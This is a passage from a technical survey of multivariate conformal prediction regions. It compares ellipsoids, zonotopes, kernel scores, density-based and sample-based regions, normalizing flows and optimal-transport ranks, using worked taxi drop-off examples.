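The regions cover 90% of the training examples by construction, but may cover fewer new ones. As with the learned boxes of Bai and colleagues, scaling every region by the same factor, computed on a separate calibration set, restores the coverage guarantee. The score is the length of the transformed residual.

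This method had the smallest average volume in 16 of 18 comparisons, across nine datasets at two coverage levels. The other methods were quantile-regression boxes, ellipsoids with one covariance matrix and ellipsoids with a nearest-neighbour covariance. On the scm20d dataset at 90% coverage, its root volume was 1.51, compared with 2.64 for both types of ellipsoid and 3.45 for the boxes. Braun and colleagues also tried combining several norms, with a different p in each quadrant around the centre. This produced asymmetric regions that fitted simulated data well, but it often overfitted when the shape also varied with the input.

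However, in tests by Braun, Berta and colleagues at 90% coverage, ellipsoids with a predicted covariance were smaller than the minimum-volume method's regions on five of eight datasets and tied on a sixth. All methods used the same point predictor, which was held fixed, so the minimum-volume method could not use joint training. The result suggests that, when the predictor is fixed, an easier training problem can matter more than a loss that directly minimizes volume.

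### Zonotopes from uncertainty inside the network

Ellipsoids and norm balls describe the residuals from outside the network. Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, instead treat some of the network's internal parameters as uncertain and work out how far the outputs could move as a result. The region is a zonotope, a convex polytope that is symmetric about its centre. It consists of all points

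c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ, with every λⱼ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gⱼ are its generators. In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three generally make a hexagon. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis.

The construction starts from a trained network f(x) and has three steps.

1. Add an uncertain variable to each output and to some of the biases in the hidden layers. A bias is a constant that the network adds to the input of a unit. When all the variables u are zero, the network gives its original prediction.
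2. Approximate the effect of small changes in u by a linear function, f(x) + D(x)u. The matrix D(x) contains the derivative of each output with respect to each variable.
3. Let each variable uⱼ range from −wⱼ to wⱼ, and choose the widths wⱼ that make the regions small while containing the calibration outputs.

The region for input x is a zonotope centred on f(x), and its generators are the columns of D(x) multiplied by their widths. If raising one bias increases both outputs, its generator points diagonally, so the region can follow a positive correlation. The same bias may have little effect for another input, so the region's shape varies with x even though the widths are fixed.

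Choosing the widths is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A calibration output lies in its region exactly when some u within the widths satisfies y − f(x) = D(x)u, which is a linear condition. Lützow and colleagues minimize the interval norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the generators, because volume is not linear in the widths. The interval norm equals half the sum of the side lengths of the smallest box around the zonotope.

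The interval norm alone is a poor guide to volume. A square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an interval norm of 2, but so does its diagonal, a line segment with the single generator (1, 1) and no area. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the norms to 2.83 for the square and 1.41 for the segment. Lützow and colleagues therefore sum the interval norm over several random rotations, which substantially reduced the size of the regions in their tests.

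The experiments covered two synthetic and eight real regression tasks with two to eight outputs, using 30 networks per task. The output variables and a random tenth of the hidden-layer biases were treated as uncertain. For tasks with up to five outputs, size was measured by average volume. For the task with eight outputs, where the exact volume of a zonotope is slow to compute, size was measured by adding up the volumes of projections onto two or three outputs at a time.

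The zonotopes were generally smaller than separately calibrated intervals at similar test coverage. The difference was large on three tasks, including one with highly correlated outputs, a forecast of solar power for each of the next four hours. On two others, a synthetic task and BlogPost, the zonotopes were close to ordinary boxes, apparently because the randomly chosen biases did not reproduce the correlation. Lützow and colleagues excluded ellipsoids and other fitted shapes because they need additional data or access to the training set. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using zonotopes over boxes, but it doesn't show how zonotopes compare with ellipsoids.

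Fitting the widths and calibrating on the same data requires fewer examples but weakens the guarantee, because each additional width gives more room for overfitting. The energy dataset has only about 77 calibration examples. If the regions contain all of them, the theory guarantees, with 90% confidence, coverage of at least 75% for the zonotopes and 95% for the separate intervals. With 1,000 calibration examples and two outputs, the figures are 98.0% and 99.6%.

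### A kernel score for curved residuals

All the shapes so far except the p-norm stars are convex. If the residuals lie along an arc, any convex region that contains the arc must also contain the empty space inside the bend. Meyer and Xu (2026) avoid this in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* with a score that uses only the residuals but does not fix the region's shape in advance.

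A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two points. The one in their experiments,

k(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖² / 2ℓ²),

is close to 1 for residuals much nearer to each other than the length ℓ, and close to 0 for those much farther apart. The method sets aside n residuals and computes the kernel for every pair, which gives an n-by-n matrix K. For a candidate residual e, let k(e) be the vector of its similarities to the n stored residuals. The score is

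s(e) = k(e, e) − k(e)ᵀ (K + γI)⁻¹ k(e),

where I is the identity matrix, γ controls the smoothing, and every similarity is first centred by subtracting averages over the stored residuals.

Meyer and Xu show that the score combines two quantities. The first, k(e, e) after centring, is large where few stored residuals lie nearby, so by itself it would give a region based on estimated density. The second is subtracted from the first and lowers the score in directions where the stored residuals vary widely, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. If the kernel is the ordinary inner product, the score reduces to a Mahalanobis distance with a small constant added to the variances, so the kernel score generalizes the ellipsoid.

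The method uses half of the calibration residuals to build the score and the other half to set the threshold, which preserves exact marginal coverage. Building the score takes on the order of n³ operations, and each later evaluation takes n². Unlike an ellipsoid, the region has no volume formula, so volumes were estimated by random sampling, and only for at most ten outputs.

On a synthetic task with two outputs and a neural network as the base model, the kernel regions were 9% smaller than the ellipses at 90% coverage and 33% smaller at 99%. At 99%, the average area was 1.04 for the kernel region, 1.29 for the Bonferroni box and 1.56 for the ellipse. Meyer and Xu explain that the most extreme residuals determine the threshold at high coverage levels. If these residuals occur in only a few directions, the ellipse still has to grow in every direction.

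The gains were larger on real data. For a dataset of blog posts with four outputs, the kernel region had 24% of the ellipsoid's volume at 90% coverage and 12% at 99%. These figures come from linear base models, which may leave curved patterns in the residuals that a neural network would remove. The ellipsoids also used one covariance matrix for all inputs, so the results do not show whether a kernel region would be smaller than an ellipsoid with a covariance predicted for each input.

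### Several separated modes

A single convex shape works badly when the output distribution has several separate peaks, or modes. Suppose a taxi passenger is equally likely to go to the railway station or to an airport 20 km away, and the drop-off point varies around each with a standard deviation of 1 km in every direction. A network trained on squared error would predict the midpoint, where a drop-off is very unlikely. The 90% Mahalanobis ellipse around this midpoint has an area of about 117 square kilometres. Two discs, one around each destination, achieve the same coverage with a total area of about 29 square kilometres.

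A union of simple shapes can reduce this waste. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Tumu and colleagues that sorts the residuals into clusters and fits a separate convex shape to each one. The shape can be a box, an ellipsoid or a convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the cluster's points. If the shapes do not overlap, the total volume is the sum of their volumes. The region remains easy to describe, but its quality depends on whether the algorithm finds the right clusters.

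This solution works best if the modes are always in the same position relative to the prediction. A trip from another part of the city might have two likely destinations only 5 km apart, in a different direction. Pooling the residuals from many such trips blurs the clusters, and shapes fitted to them will contain empty space for most trips. The kernel score has the same limitation, because its region also keeps one shape and only moves with the prediction. The pieces can move independently only if the model predicts where the outputs are likely to fall for each input.

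## Regions built from a learned distribution of the outputs

A network trained on squared error learns only the average output for each input. A network can instead be trained to learn the conditional distribution, which describes how likely each combination of outputs is for a given input. For the taxi passenger with two likely destinations, the predicted distribution would have a peak at each destination.

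The mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, is a simple example. For each input x it produces the weights, centres and spreads of several Gaussian distributions, and the predicted density f̂(y | x) is their weighted sum. Training maximizes the density at the observed outputs. If the density is correct, its highest-density region at a given coverage level is the smallest region with that coverage, and it can have any shape and any number of pieces.

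### Why density level sets have the smallest volume

The highest-density region, a level set of the density, has the smallest volume of any region with probability at least 1−α. To prove this for a fixed input, let f be the true density of the output, and let H contain all outputs where f is at least a cut-off t, chosen so that H has probability 1−α. Let C be any other region with probability at least 1−α. Then H∖C is the part of H outside C, and C∖H is the part of C outside H.

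The density is at least t everywhere in H∖C and below t everywhere in C∖H. Since C has at least as much probability as H, and they share their overlap, C∖H must have at least as much probability as H∖C. Therefore

t · vol(H∖C) ≤ P(H∖C) ≤ P(C∖H) ≤ t · vol(C∖H).

Dividing by t and adding the volume of the overlap gives vol(H) ≤ vol(C).

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that using one probability cut-off for all inputs minimizes the average number of labels in a classifier's prediction sets at a given marginal coverage. The argument also holds for volume if density replaces probability. A single density cut-off therefore gives the smallest average volume at 90% marginal coverage, whereas a separate cut-off for each input gives the smallest region that covers 90% for that input.

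### Two density scores

Dheur and colleagues use the name DR-CP for the method with a single cut-off. Its score is the negative density,

s(x, y) = −f̂(y | x).

If the calibrated threshold is q, the region contains every output with a density of at least −q. Checking whether a point is in the region takes one density evaluation, but the boundary usually has no formula.

Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern (2020), in *CD-split and HPD-split*, introduced a score that lets the cut-off vary with the input. They called the method HPD-split, and Dheur and colleagues call it C-HDR. The score is the predicted probability of an output at least as dense as the candidate:

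s(x, y) = P( f̂(Ŷ | x) ≥ f̂(y | x) ),

where Ŷ is a random output from the predicted distribution. The score is 0 at the highest peak and approaches 1 far out in the tails. A calibrated threshold of 0.93 means that the region for every input is the model's own 93% highest-density region.

Suppose half of all taxi trips stay in the inner city and half go to the suburbs. The drop-off points are Gaussian around the predicted point, with a standard deviation in every direction of 1 km for inner-city trips and 3 km for suburban ones. If the network has learned these distributions exactly and calibration data are unlimited, the regions have the following areas, in square kilometres, at 90% coverage.

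| Score | Inner-city trip | Suburban trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CP | 24.6 | 97.0 | 60.8 |
| C-HDR | 14.5 | 130.2 | 72.3 |

DR-CP's regions have a smaller average area than C-HDR's, but they cover 98% of inner-city trips and only 82% of suburban ones, whereas C-HDR's regions cover 90% of each.

A single cut-off can even produce an empty region when the density for an uncertain input is below the cut-off everywhere. In the taxi example, suburban trips get empty regions at any coverage target below 44%. At a 90% target, empty regions can still occur if a small share of inputs is far more uncertain than the rest, because covering those inputs would add a lot of volume for little gain in marginal coverage.

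With C-HDR, calibration can fully correct some errors in the density. If the network predicts half the true standard deviation for every trip, the calibrated threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, and the discs have exactly the right size. The predicted densities are wrong, but they still rank the possible drop-off points for each trip correctly.

This correction requires an accurate score. Izbicki and colleagues calculate it by numerical integration, which is practical for one output. For several outputs, Dheur and colleagues draw 100 samples from the model and count how many have a density at least as high as the candidate's. In the example with halved standard deviations, about 29% of calibration outputs would have a lower density than all 100 samples and therefore a score of 1. Since this is more than 10%, the threshold would also be 1 and the region would be the whole plane. A badly overconfident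 model therefore needs many more samples or an exact calculation.

### Regions from samples alone

Some generative models, such as generative adversarial networks and many diffusion models, produce random outputs for a given input but provide no convenient way to calculate the density of those outputs. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced PCP, a method for such models.

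1. For each calibration example, draw L samples from the model.
2. Use the distance from the true output to the nearest sample as the score.
3. Take the usual conformal threshold q from these scores.
4. For a new input, draw L new samples and return the union of the balls of radius q around them.

In this small example, the model draws three samples per trip and there are nine calibration trips, so the threshold at the 90% level is the largest of the nine scores. For one calibration trip, the samples are at (2, 1), (3, 5) and (6, 5), in kilometres east and north of the centre, and the passenger gets out at (3, 4.2). The nearest sample is 0.8 km away, so the score is 0.8. The largest of the nine scores is 1.0.

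For a new trip, the samples are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (8, 6). The region consists of three discs of radius 1 km, one centred on each sample. The first two overlap, so the region has two pieces and a total area of about 8.2 km². It contains a drop-off at (7.5, 6.8), which is 0.94 km from the third sample, but not one at (4, 3), which lies between the two pieces.

The region changes if the model draws new samples. Marginal coverage still holds, because each example's random samples can be treated as part of the example, and the enlarged examples are still exchangeable. The coverage is an average over the random draws as well as the data.

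Wang and colleagues applied PCP to taxi trips in New York. The region covered the most popular destinations, such as downtown Manhattan and the LaGuardia and JFK airports, and left out much of the area between them. They used 1,000 samples per trip for these two-output regions, compared with 40 in their single-output experiments. Adding samples shrank the regions quickly at first and then more slowly.

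Every sample gets a ball of the same size, even one in an unlikely place. HD-PCP, a variant from the same paper, removes the samples with the lowest predicted density before placing the balls, so it needs a model that provides a density. Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the samples in their experiments. Their pseudocode chooses this share by comparing region sizes on the calibration set, so the exact coverage guarantee no longer holds.

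PCP also uses the same radius for every input, so the total volume can never exceed that of L separate balls, however uncertain the input is. Dheur and colleagues' C-PCP adapts the radius to the input. It draws a second set of K samples from the model and computes the distance from each to the nearest sample in the original set. The score of a candidate output is the share of these K distances that are no larger than the candidate's own distance to the nearest original sample.

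Suppose K is 10 and the calibrated threshold is 0.9. A candidate is in the region if at most nine of the ten distances are less than or equal to its own, so it must be closer than the farthest of the ten points. If the largest distance is 0.6 km for an easy trip and 2.4 km for a difficult one, the regions are discs with those radii.

CP²-PCP, from *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024), also draws a second set of samples. In the version Dheur and colleagues describe, the score is the candidate's distance divided by a high quantile of the second set's distances. Unlike the share in C-PCP, this ratio has no upper limit, so it can still differ between outputs that lie beyond all the samples. How evenly the method covers different inputs depends on how close the learned distribution is to the true one.

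### The density behind the balls

Dheur and colleagues showed that PCP and C-PCP closely correspond to DR-CP and C-HDR with a particular density. To construct it, place a Gaussian of the same width around each sample ỹ₁, …, ỹ_L and take the highest one at every point:

f_max(y | x) = max over l of φ(y − ỹ_l) / C,

where φ is the Gaussian density and C is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The highest Gaussian at any point belongs to the nearest sample, and its height falls as the distance to that sample grows. Ranking outputs by −f_max is therefore the same as ranking them by their distance to the nearest sample. Conformal regions depend only on the ranking of the scores, so DR-CP with this density gives the PCP region. The same substitution in C-HDR gives C-PCP.

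The match between PCP and DR-CP is exact only if one leaves out the constant C, which depends on how much the Gaussians overlap and can therefore differ between inputs. Dheur and colleagues' proof treats C as the same for all inputs. In C-PCP the constant cancels, because all comparisons are within one input. However, C-PCP draws its second set of samples from the original model, whereas a strict application of C-HDR would draw them from f_max.

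The result explains why PCP and C-PCP differ in much the same way as DR-CP and C-HDR. It also shows why PCP can produce larger regions than necessary. Even if the generative model is perfect, f_max is a crude estimate of its density, with an equally high peak at every sample.

### Clusters instead of single samples

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, replace the individual balls with a smaller number of ellipsoids. Their method, CP4Gen, also needs only samples from the model. It sorts the samples for each input into clusters with the k-means algorithm, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. For cluster k it then computes the mean μₖ, the covariance matrix Σₖ and the share wₖ of samples in the cluster. The score is

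s(x, y) = −log max over k of wₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ),

where N is the Gaussian density. A small constant added to the variances keeps the calculation stable when a cluster has few samples.

The region is a union of ellipsoids, at most one per cluster. An output belongs to the ellipsoid of cluster k if its squared Mahalanobis distance from μₖ is at most

c + 2 log wₖ − log det Σₖ,

where calibration sets the constant c for all clusters and inputs. A cluster with few samples therefore gets a smaller ellipsoid, or none at all. Suppose two clusters have the same covariance matrix but contain 90% and 10% of the samples. If the larger cluster's ellipsoid extends 2.4 standard deviations from its centre, the smaller one's extends only about 1.2. PCP would put a ball of the same size around every sample in both.

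If the number of clusters equals the number of samples, CP4Gen reduces to PCP. Yang and colleagues choose the number of clusters that gives the smallest regions on the training data. They also count the convex pieces that make up a region, since a region with many pieces is harder to use. A wind farm operator can plan more easily for speeds between 10 and 20 m/s than for four intervals separated by narrow gaps, which may only reflect noise in the samples.

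Yang and colleagues argue that, if the true distribution is Gaussian and the model has learned it, their regions approach the highest-density region as the number of samples grows, but PCP's do not. A direct calculation for two outputs with unit variance supports this. PCP includes an output whenever at least one sample is close to it, so with very many samples the chance of inclusion falls gradually as the density falls, without a sharp cut-off. At 90% coverage, the expected area of PCP's region approaches 18.1 as the number of samples grows, compared with 14.5 for the smallest region.

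In experiments with 30 samples per input, CP4Gen's regions were 3% to 21% smaller than PCP's on ten of eleven real datasets. Nine of the eleven datasets had only one output. The selected number of clusters was one on nine datasets and on all four simulated-rainfall tasks. In those cases the region was a single interval or ellipsoid, so most of the improvement over PCP did not come from separating several modes. For the taxi data, the selected number was 30, which made CP4Gen equivalent to PCP.

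Yang and colleagues also suggest that the gain is larger for strongly correlated outputs. In one case they cite, CP4Gen reduced the region by 14% for rainfall in Miami and Key West, but by only 6% for the averages of the two hemispheres. In their overall results, however, the reduction was smaller for rainfall (about 7%) than for the hemispheres (about 12%).

### When the learned distribution is wrong

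These methods require estimating a whole distribution, which is much harder than predicting an average. An incorrect density does not affect marginal coverage, but it can make the regions very large.

Suppose the network predicts only the station in the earlier example, where half of the passengers go to an airport 20 km away. To cover 90% of trips, the disc around the station must extend past the airport, which gives it an area of about 1,370 square kilometres. The earlier two discs had a total area of 29 square kilometres, and even the single ellipse around the midpoint, which uses no learned distribution, covered only 117. PCP has the same problem if the generative model never produces a sample near the airport. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model may give wide and uninformative regions.

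Users can look for such errors before calibration by checking the predicted density on validation data. In simulations with one output, Izbicki and colleagues found that density estimates with a smaller squared error generally led to smaller regions and better conditional coverage. They recommend choosing the density model with the smallest estimated error. With 1,000 examples, adding up to 5,000 irrelevant inputs did not make their regions much worse, because the estimator selected the relevant inputs automatically. These results do not show how well density estimation works with many outputs.

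### Many outputs and slow sampling

Balls around samples become less efficient as the number of outputs grows. With M samples from a smooth distribution, the typical gap between neighbouring samples shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/d), where d is the number of outputs. Halving the gaps takes four times as many samples with two outputs, but 1,024 times as many with ten. With a fixed number of samples, the balls have to be larger as d grows to reach the target coverage.

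Fitting ellipsoids to clusters reduces this problem, because the method no longer has to fill the space with balls. With many outputs, a cluster may have too few samples to estimate a full covariance matrix, so Yang and colleagues suggest one with fewer free entries. They have not tested this on a large output. Their climate model predicts rainfall at 18,432 grid points, but they reduced these to between two and four numbers before constructing regions. DR-CP and C-HDR avoid balls if the model provides a density, but the density also becomes harder to learn as the number of outputs grows.

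Sampling can also take a long time. With 2,048 calibration examples and two sets of 100 samples, as in Dheur and colleagues' experiments, C-PCP draws about 410,000 outputs before its first prediction. But calibration happens only once, and each later input needs 200 draws, which can run in parallel. C-PCP can reuse these samples to check any number of candidate outputs for that input. DR-CP needs no samples to calibrate or to check membership, so it is faster when the density is quick to evaluate. PCP is convenient when the samples already exist, as in weather forecasting, where a forecast often consists of many simulated outcomes.

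## Regions mapped from a ball by normalizing flows or optimal transport

Conformal prediction must rank errors, but vectors have no natural order. Ranking error vectors by length ignores their direction. Ndiaye (2025), in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets*, gives the example of the residuals (2, 2) and (2, −2), which have the same length even though the two outputs err in the same direction in the first case and in opposite directions in the second. A given length also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, because a disc of radius 2 may contain nearly all of one network's errors and very few of another's.

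With a single output, the distribution function solves this problem. Let F(z) be the probability of an error no larger than z. For a continuous distribution, the transformed error 2F(z) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and its distance from zero measures how extreme the error is. The errors with a distance of at most 0.9 form the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile, even if the distribution is skewed.

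Flow and transport methods fit a similar map for vectors, which sends outputs or residuals to a simple reference distribution. The score is the mapped point's distance from the centre of that distribution. The prediction region is the set of outputs that the map sends into a ball around that centre, and it can be curved and lopsided.

### Normalizing flows and latent-space scores

A normalizing flow is a neural network that represents a complicated distribution as a smooth, invertible transformation of a simple one. In the conditional version, the output is y = t(z, x), where x is the input and z is a standard Gaussian vector with as many coordinates as y. The space of z is the latent space. Since the map is invertible, the flow also gives a density:

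f̂(y | x) = φ(z) · |det ∂z/∂y|, with z = t⁻¹(y, x).

Here φ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant is the factor by which the inverse map expands small volumes around y. Training maximizes the density at the observed outputs. A flow usually consists of many simple layers, which make the determinant easy to compute. A coupling layer, for example, leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and shift for the others, so its determinant is the product of the scale factors.

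*CONTRA* introduced a four-step method of the same name that scores outputs in the latent space. Dheur and colleagues' L-CP uses the same score.

1. Train the flow on the training set.
2. For each calibration example, invert the flow to find the latent point of the true output, and use its distance from the origin as the score.
3. Take the usual conformal threshold q from these scores.
4. For a new input x, map the ball ‖z‖ ≤ q back to the output space with t(·, x).

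With two outputs and an exact flow, 90% of latent points lie within 2.15 of the origin. If calibrating for 90% coverage gives a threshold of 2.6 instead, the flow assigns the resulting region 96.6% probability, so it was overconfident. The flow maps the same ball to a different region for each input. If the latent points had exactly the same distribution for every input, each region would have the correct conditional coverage.

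Checking whether an output lies in the region takes one inversion of the map. Drawing the region only requires mapping points from the surface of the ball, because the map sends the ball's boundary to the region's boundary.

A variant called ResCONTRA works with an existing regressor. It uses one part of the data to train the regressor, another to train a flow on the residuals and a third to calibrate the ball. The region is the prediction plus the image of the ball.

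### One connected piece

A continuous map sends a ball to a connected set, so every CONTRA or L-CP region is a single piece. PCP, which places balls around samples, can return many scattered pieces. *CONTRA* describes connectedness as an advantage because it makes regions easier to interpret.

The disadvantage appears when the outputs have separate modes, since the region must then include improbable outputs connecting them. When the output is one-dimensional, the region must include the entire gap. Suppose half of the outputs are near 0 and half near 20, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. Two intervals with a total length of 6.6 contain 90% of the outputs, but an exact flow gives a single interval of length 22.6, from −1.28 to 21.28.

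With two outputs, the bridge could be very narrow, but maximum-likelihood training does not favour narrow bridges. In the taxi example, the passenger is equally likely to go to the station or to the airport, which we place 20 km due east of the station. One exact flow leaves the north–south coordinate unchanged and reshapes only the east–west coordinate. Its 90% region covers about 97 km², most of it in a bridge 4.3 km wide, compared with 29 km² for two separate discs and 117 km² for a single ellipse. Another exact flow might have a much narrower bridge, but it would give the same density and so the same likelihood.

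Keeping the region connected adds little volume if the modes are close together or the space between them is fairly well filled. On real taxi data, CONTRA's regions were about as small as PCP's. A user who expects well-separated modes can instead use the flow's density as the score, as in DR-CP, which allows the region to split into separate pieces.

### ST-DQR and volume-sorted prediction sets

Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning*, had already built regions in a latent space. Their method, ST-DQR, extends directional quantile regression. Directional quantile regression estimates a boundary for each direction with, say, 90% of the outputs on one side, and keeps the points on that side of every boundary. The resulting region is always convex, so it fits a round cloud of outputs well but a V-shaped one badly.

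Feldman and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder network maps outputs to latent vectors that should be approximately Gaussian, and its decoder network maps these vectors back. Directional quantile regression gives a convex region in the latent space, which the decoder can map to a nonconvex region in the output space, such as a V shape.

Directional regions need calibration even with unlimited data. If the latent points are standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the 90% boundaries enclose a disc of radius 1.28, which contains only 56% of the points. In three dimensions, a ball of the same radius contains 35%.

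Unlike a flow, an autoencoder can use a latent vector with fewer coordinates than the output, which makes the method more practical with many outputs. But an autoencoder is not exactly invertible, so there is no exact way to map a calibrated latent region back to the output space. *CONTRA* explains that ST-DQR instead decodes sample points from the latent region and places balls around them, as PCP does.

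Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Volume-Sorted Prediction Set*, combine a flow with balls around samples. For each input, they draw samples from the flow and keep the K with the largest |det ∂z/∂y|. Where this determinant is large, a small part of the output space corresponds to a large part of the latent space, which suggests that outputs are dense there. They then calibrate the balls around these K samples as in PCP, and the resulting region can have several pieces.

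The density has two factors, the determinant and φ(z). Luo and Zhou leave φ(z) out of the sorting because sampling already favours likely latent points. However, if the outputs are Gaussian and the flow is linear, the determinant is the same everywhere, so sorting by it gives an arbitrary order. HD-PCP avoids this by ranking samples by their full density.

On six real datasets with two outputs, the volume-sorted regions were 29% to 79% smaller than ST-DQR's. The two methods also used different generative models, so the comparison does not show how much the sorting contributed. The coverage guarantee also has a gap. The proof assumes that the choice of K does not depend on the calibration set, but the published algorithm uses that set to compute the radius for each K before choosing the K with the smallest regions. Computing these trial radii on separate data would fix this.

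### Ranks from optimal transport

Many different maps can turn the same errors into the same reference distribution, and they may rank the errors differently. Optimal transport selects one of these maps. Let S be a random error with distribution P, and let Q be the reference distribution. Among all maps T for which T(S) has distribution Q, the optimal transport map minimizes the average squared distance

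E‖S − T(S)‖².

If P has a density and both distributions have finite variance, T is the gradient of a convex function by Brenier's theorem, so (T(s) − T(s′)) · (s − s′) ≥ 0 for any errors s and s′. In one dimension, this means a larger error never maps to a smaller value. If the reference is uniform between −1 and 1, the optimal map is 2F − 1, as in the single-output case.

For vectors, a common reference distribution on the ball of radius 1 has a uniform direction and a distance from the centre that is uniform between 0 and 1. If T maps the errors to this distribution, the rank of an error s is ‖T(s)‖, and 90% of errors have a rank of at most 0.9.

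With a finite sample, finding the map becomes the assignment problem of pairing the errors with an equal number of reference points to minimize the total squared distance. Suppose a taxi network's errors, in kilometres east and north, are (0.1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −2). Let the reference points be the centre and four points at distance 1 to the east, north, west and south. The best assignment sends (0.1, 0) to the centre and each of the other errors to the point in its own direction. The 3 km eastward error and the 1 km northward error both have rank 1, because each is the most extreme error in its direction.

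Klein, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* that these ranks generalize the Mahalanobis score. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and the reference is a standard Gaussian, T is linear and ‖T(s)‖ is the Mahalanobis distance. For other error distributions, T can be nonlinear.

Optimal transport does not remove the bridge between two modes. In the station-and-airport example, the flow that reshapes only the east–west coordinate is also the optimal transport map to a Gaussian, so exact optimal transport gives the same 97-square-kilometre region.

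### Fitting the transport map on separate data

An estimated map does not send new errors exactly to the reference distribution, so a ball of radius 0.9 may contain fewer than 90% of the mapped errors. Klein and colleagues therefore use the norm ‖T(s)‖ as an ordinary conformal score and calibrate the radius. If the map is estimated on data separate from the calibration data, the coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the map is.

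To estimate the map, they use entropic regularization, which replaces one-to-one pairing with a weighted average of m reference points:

T(s) = Σⱼ pⱼ(s) uⱼ, where pⱼ(s) is proportional to exp(−(‖s − uⱼ‖² − gⱼ)/ε).

The iterative Sinkhorn algorithm chooses the numbers gⱼ so that every reference point receives its share of the errors. The parameter ε controls the smoothing. The map sends every error close to the centre if ε is very large and overfits the sample if it is very small. Klein and colleagues used 32,768 reference points in their main experiments and found that ε = 0.1 worked best overall. Each new score requires a distance calculation for every reference point.

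Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer (2025), in *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*, solve the assignment problem without this smoothing. They use one part of the calibration set to compute the assignment and the remaining n₂ examples to set the threshold. The solution also assigns any new error to a reference point, so several errors can share a rank. Coverage is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + c/(n₂+1), where c is the largest number of tied ranks. Solving the assignment for n errors takes on the order of n³ operations.

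When the score is computed from residuals and the map does not depend on the input, as in the basic version of both methods, the region has the same shape for every input and shifts with the prediction.

### Including each candidate in the assignment

Thurin and colleagues' split leaves fewer examples for setting the threshold. Ndiaye avoids the split by including each candidate output in the assignment. This makes the method a form of full conformal prediction, although the network needs no retraining.

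One method fixes n+1 reference points in advance. For each candidate with residual z, it finds the best assignment of z and the n calibration residuals to these points. If z is the true residual, all n+1 residuals are treated alike, so z is equally likely to be assigned to any reference point. The region contains every candidate whose residual is assigned to one of the reference points closest to the centre. With 99 calibration residuals and 90 accepted reference points, coverage is exactly 90%, provided that no two residuals are equal and the best assignment is unique.

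There are infinitely many candidates, but a single set of calculations covers them all. If the candidate takes reference point j, the total cost is

‖z − mⱼ‖² + ℓⱼ,

where ℓⱼ is the lowest cost of assigning the calibration residuals to the other n points. Since ℓⱼ does not depend on z, it only has to be computed once. Each candidate then takes the reference point with the smallest sum.

In a one-dimensional example, the calibration residuals are −1 and 1, and the reference points are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. If the candidate takes the middle point, the other two residuals cost 2/9. If it takes an outer point, they cost 10/9. The candidate therefore takes the middle point instead of the right-hand one when

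z² + 2/9 < (z − 2/3)² + 10/9,

which simplifies to z < 1. By symmetry, the middle point's candidates are those between −1 and 1. The method has recovered the gaps between the sorted residuals, which is how ordinary conformal prediction works with one output.

In higher dimensions, the comparison between two reference points is still a linear inequality in z. The candidates for each reference point therefore form a polyhedron, and the region is a union of polyhedra. Ndiaye computes all the costs ℓⱼ in about n³ operations. The polyhedra can also provide a full predictive distribution by assigning each one probability 1/(n+1), with the user choosing how to spread that probability inside it.

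### Transport maps that depend on the input

Kondratyev, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Optimal Transport Meets Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, learn a transport map that changes with the input. They train a network φ(u, x) that is convex in the reference point u but can depend on the input x in any way. Its gradient with respect to u maps reference points to outputs. To go in the other direction, one solves

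maximize uᵀy − φ(u, x) over u.

The solution is the reference point for output y, and its length is the score. Training minimizes the average of φ at random reference points plus the average of the maximum above at the training outputs. Solving this problem for every training example is slow, so one version trains another network to predict the solution.

Kondratyev and colleagues also prove that the ball gives the smallest possible region under a certain condition. The density of the outputs at y is the reference density at u multiplied by the Jacobian determinant of the map from y to u. If the determinant depends only on ‖u‖, and the product decreases as ‖u‖ grows, then lower ranks always mean higher density, so the region is the highest-density region. Gaussian outputs with a Gaussian reference satisfy this condition.

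Suppose a taxi passenger is going to either the station or the airport. The exact map sends the midpoint between the two to the centre of the reference distribution, so the midpoint gets the lowest rank of any point, although a drop-off there is extremely unlikely.

### Learning the transport cost that minimizes volume

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, change the distance that defines the optimal map. Squared Euclidean distance treats all directions equally, which can make the region larger than necessary. They replace it with

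c_M(s, u) = (s − u)ᵀ M (s − u),

where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Each M gives a different map and therefore a different region. Multiplying M by a constant does not affect the map, so they set its determinant to 1.

To compare matrices, they need the volume of the region as a function of M. Let G_M be the optimal map from reference points to residuals, and let B be the reference ball with probability 1−α. The region is the prediction plus G_M(B). Near a reference point u, the map multiplies small volumes by the determinant of its derivative, so the region's volume is

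V(M) = ∫_B det ∇G_M(u) du.

If U is a random point drawn from the reference distribution, with density f_Q, this integral equals the average of det ∇G_M(U) / f_Q(U), with points outside B counted as zero. The method can therefore estimate the volume by averaging this ratio over sampled reference points and search for a better M.

1. Train the base model, and compute its residuals on separate estimation data.
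2. For the current M, fit a neural network that approximates G_M. The fitting loss compares the density that the network implies with a smoothed estimate of the residuals' density.
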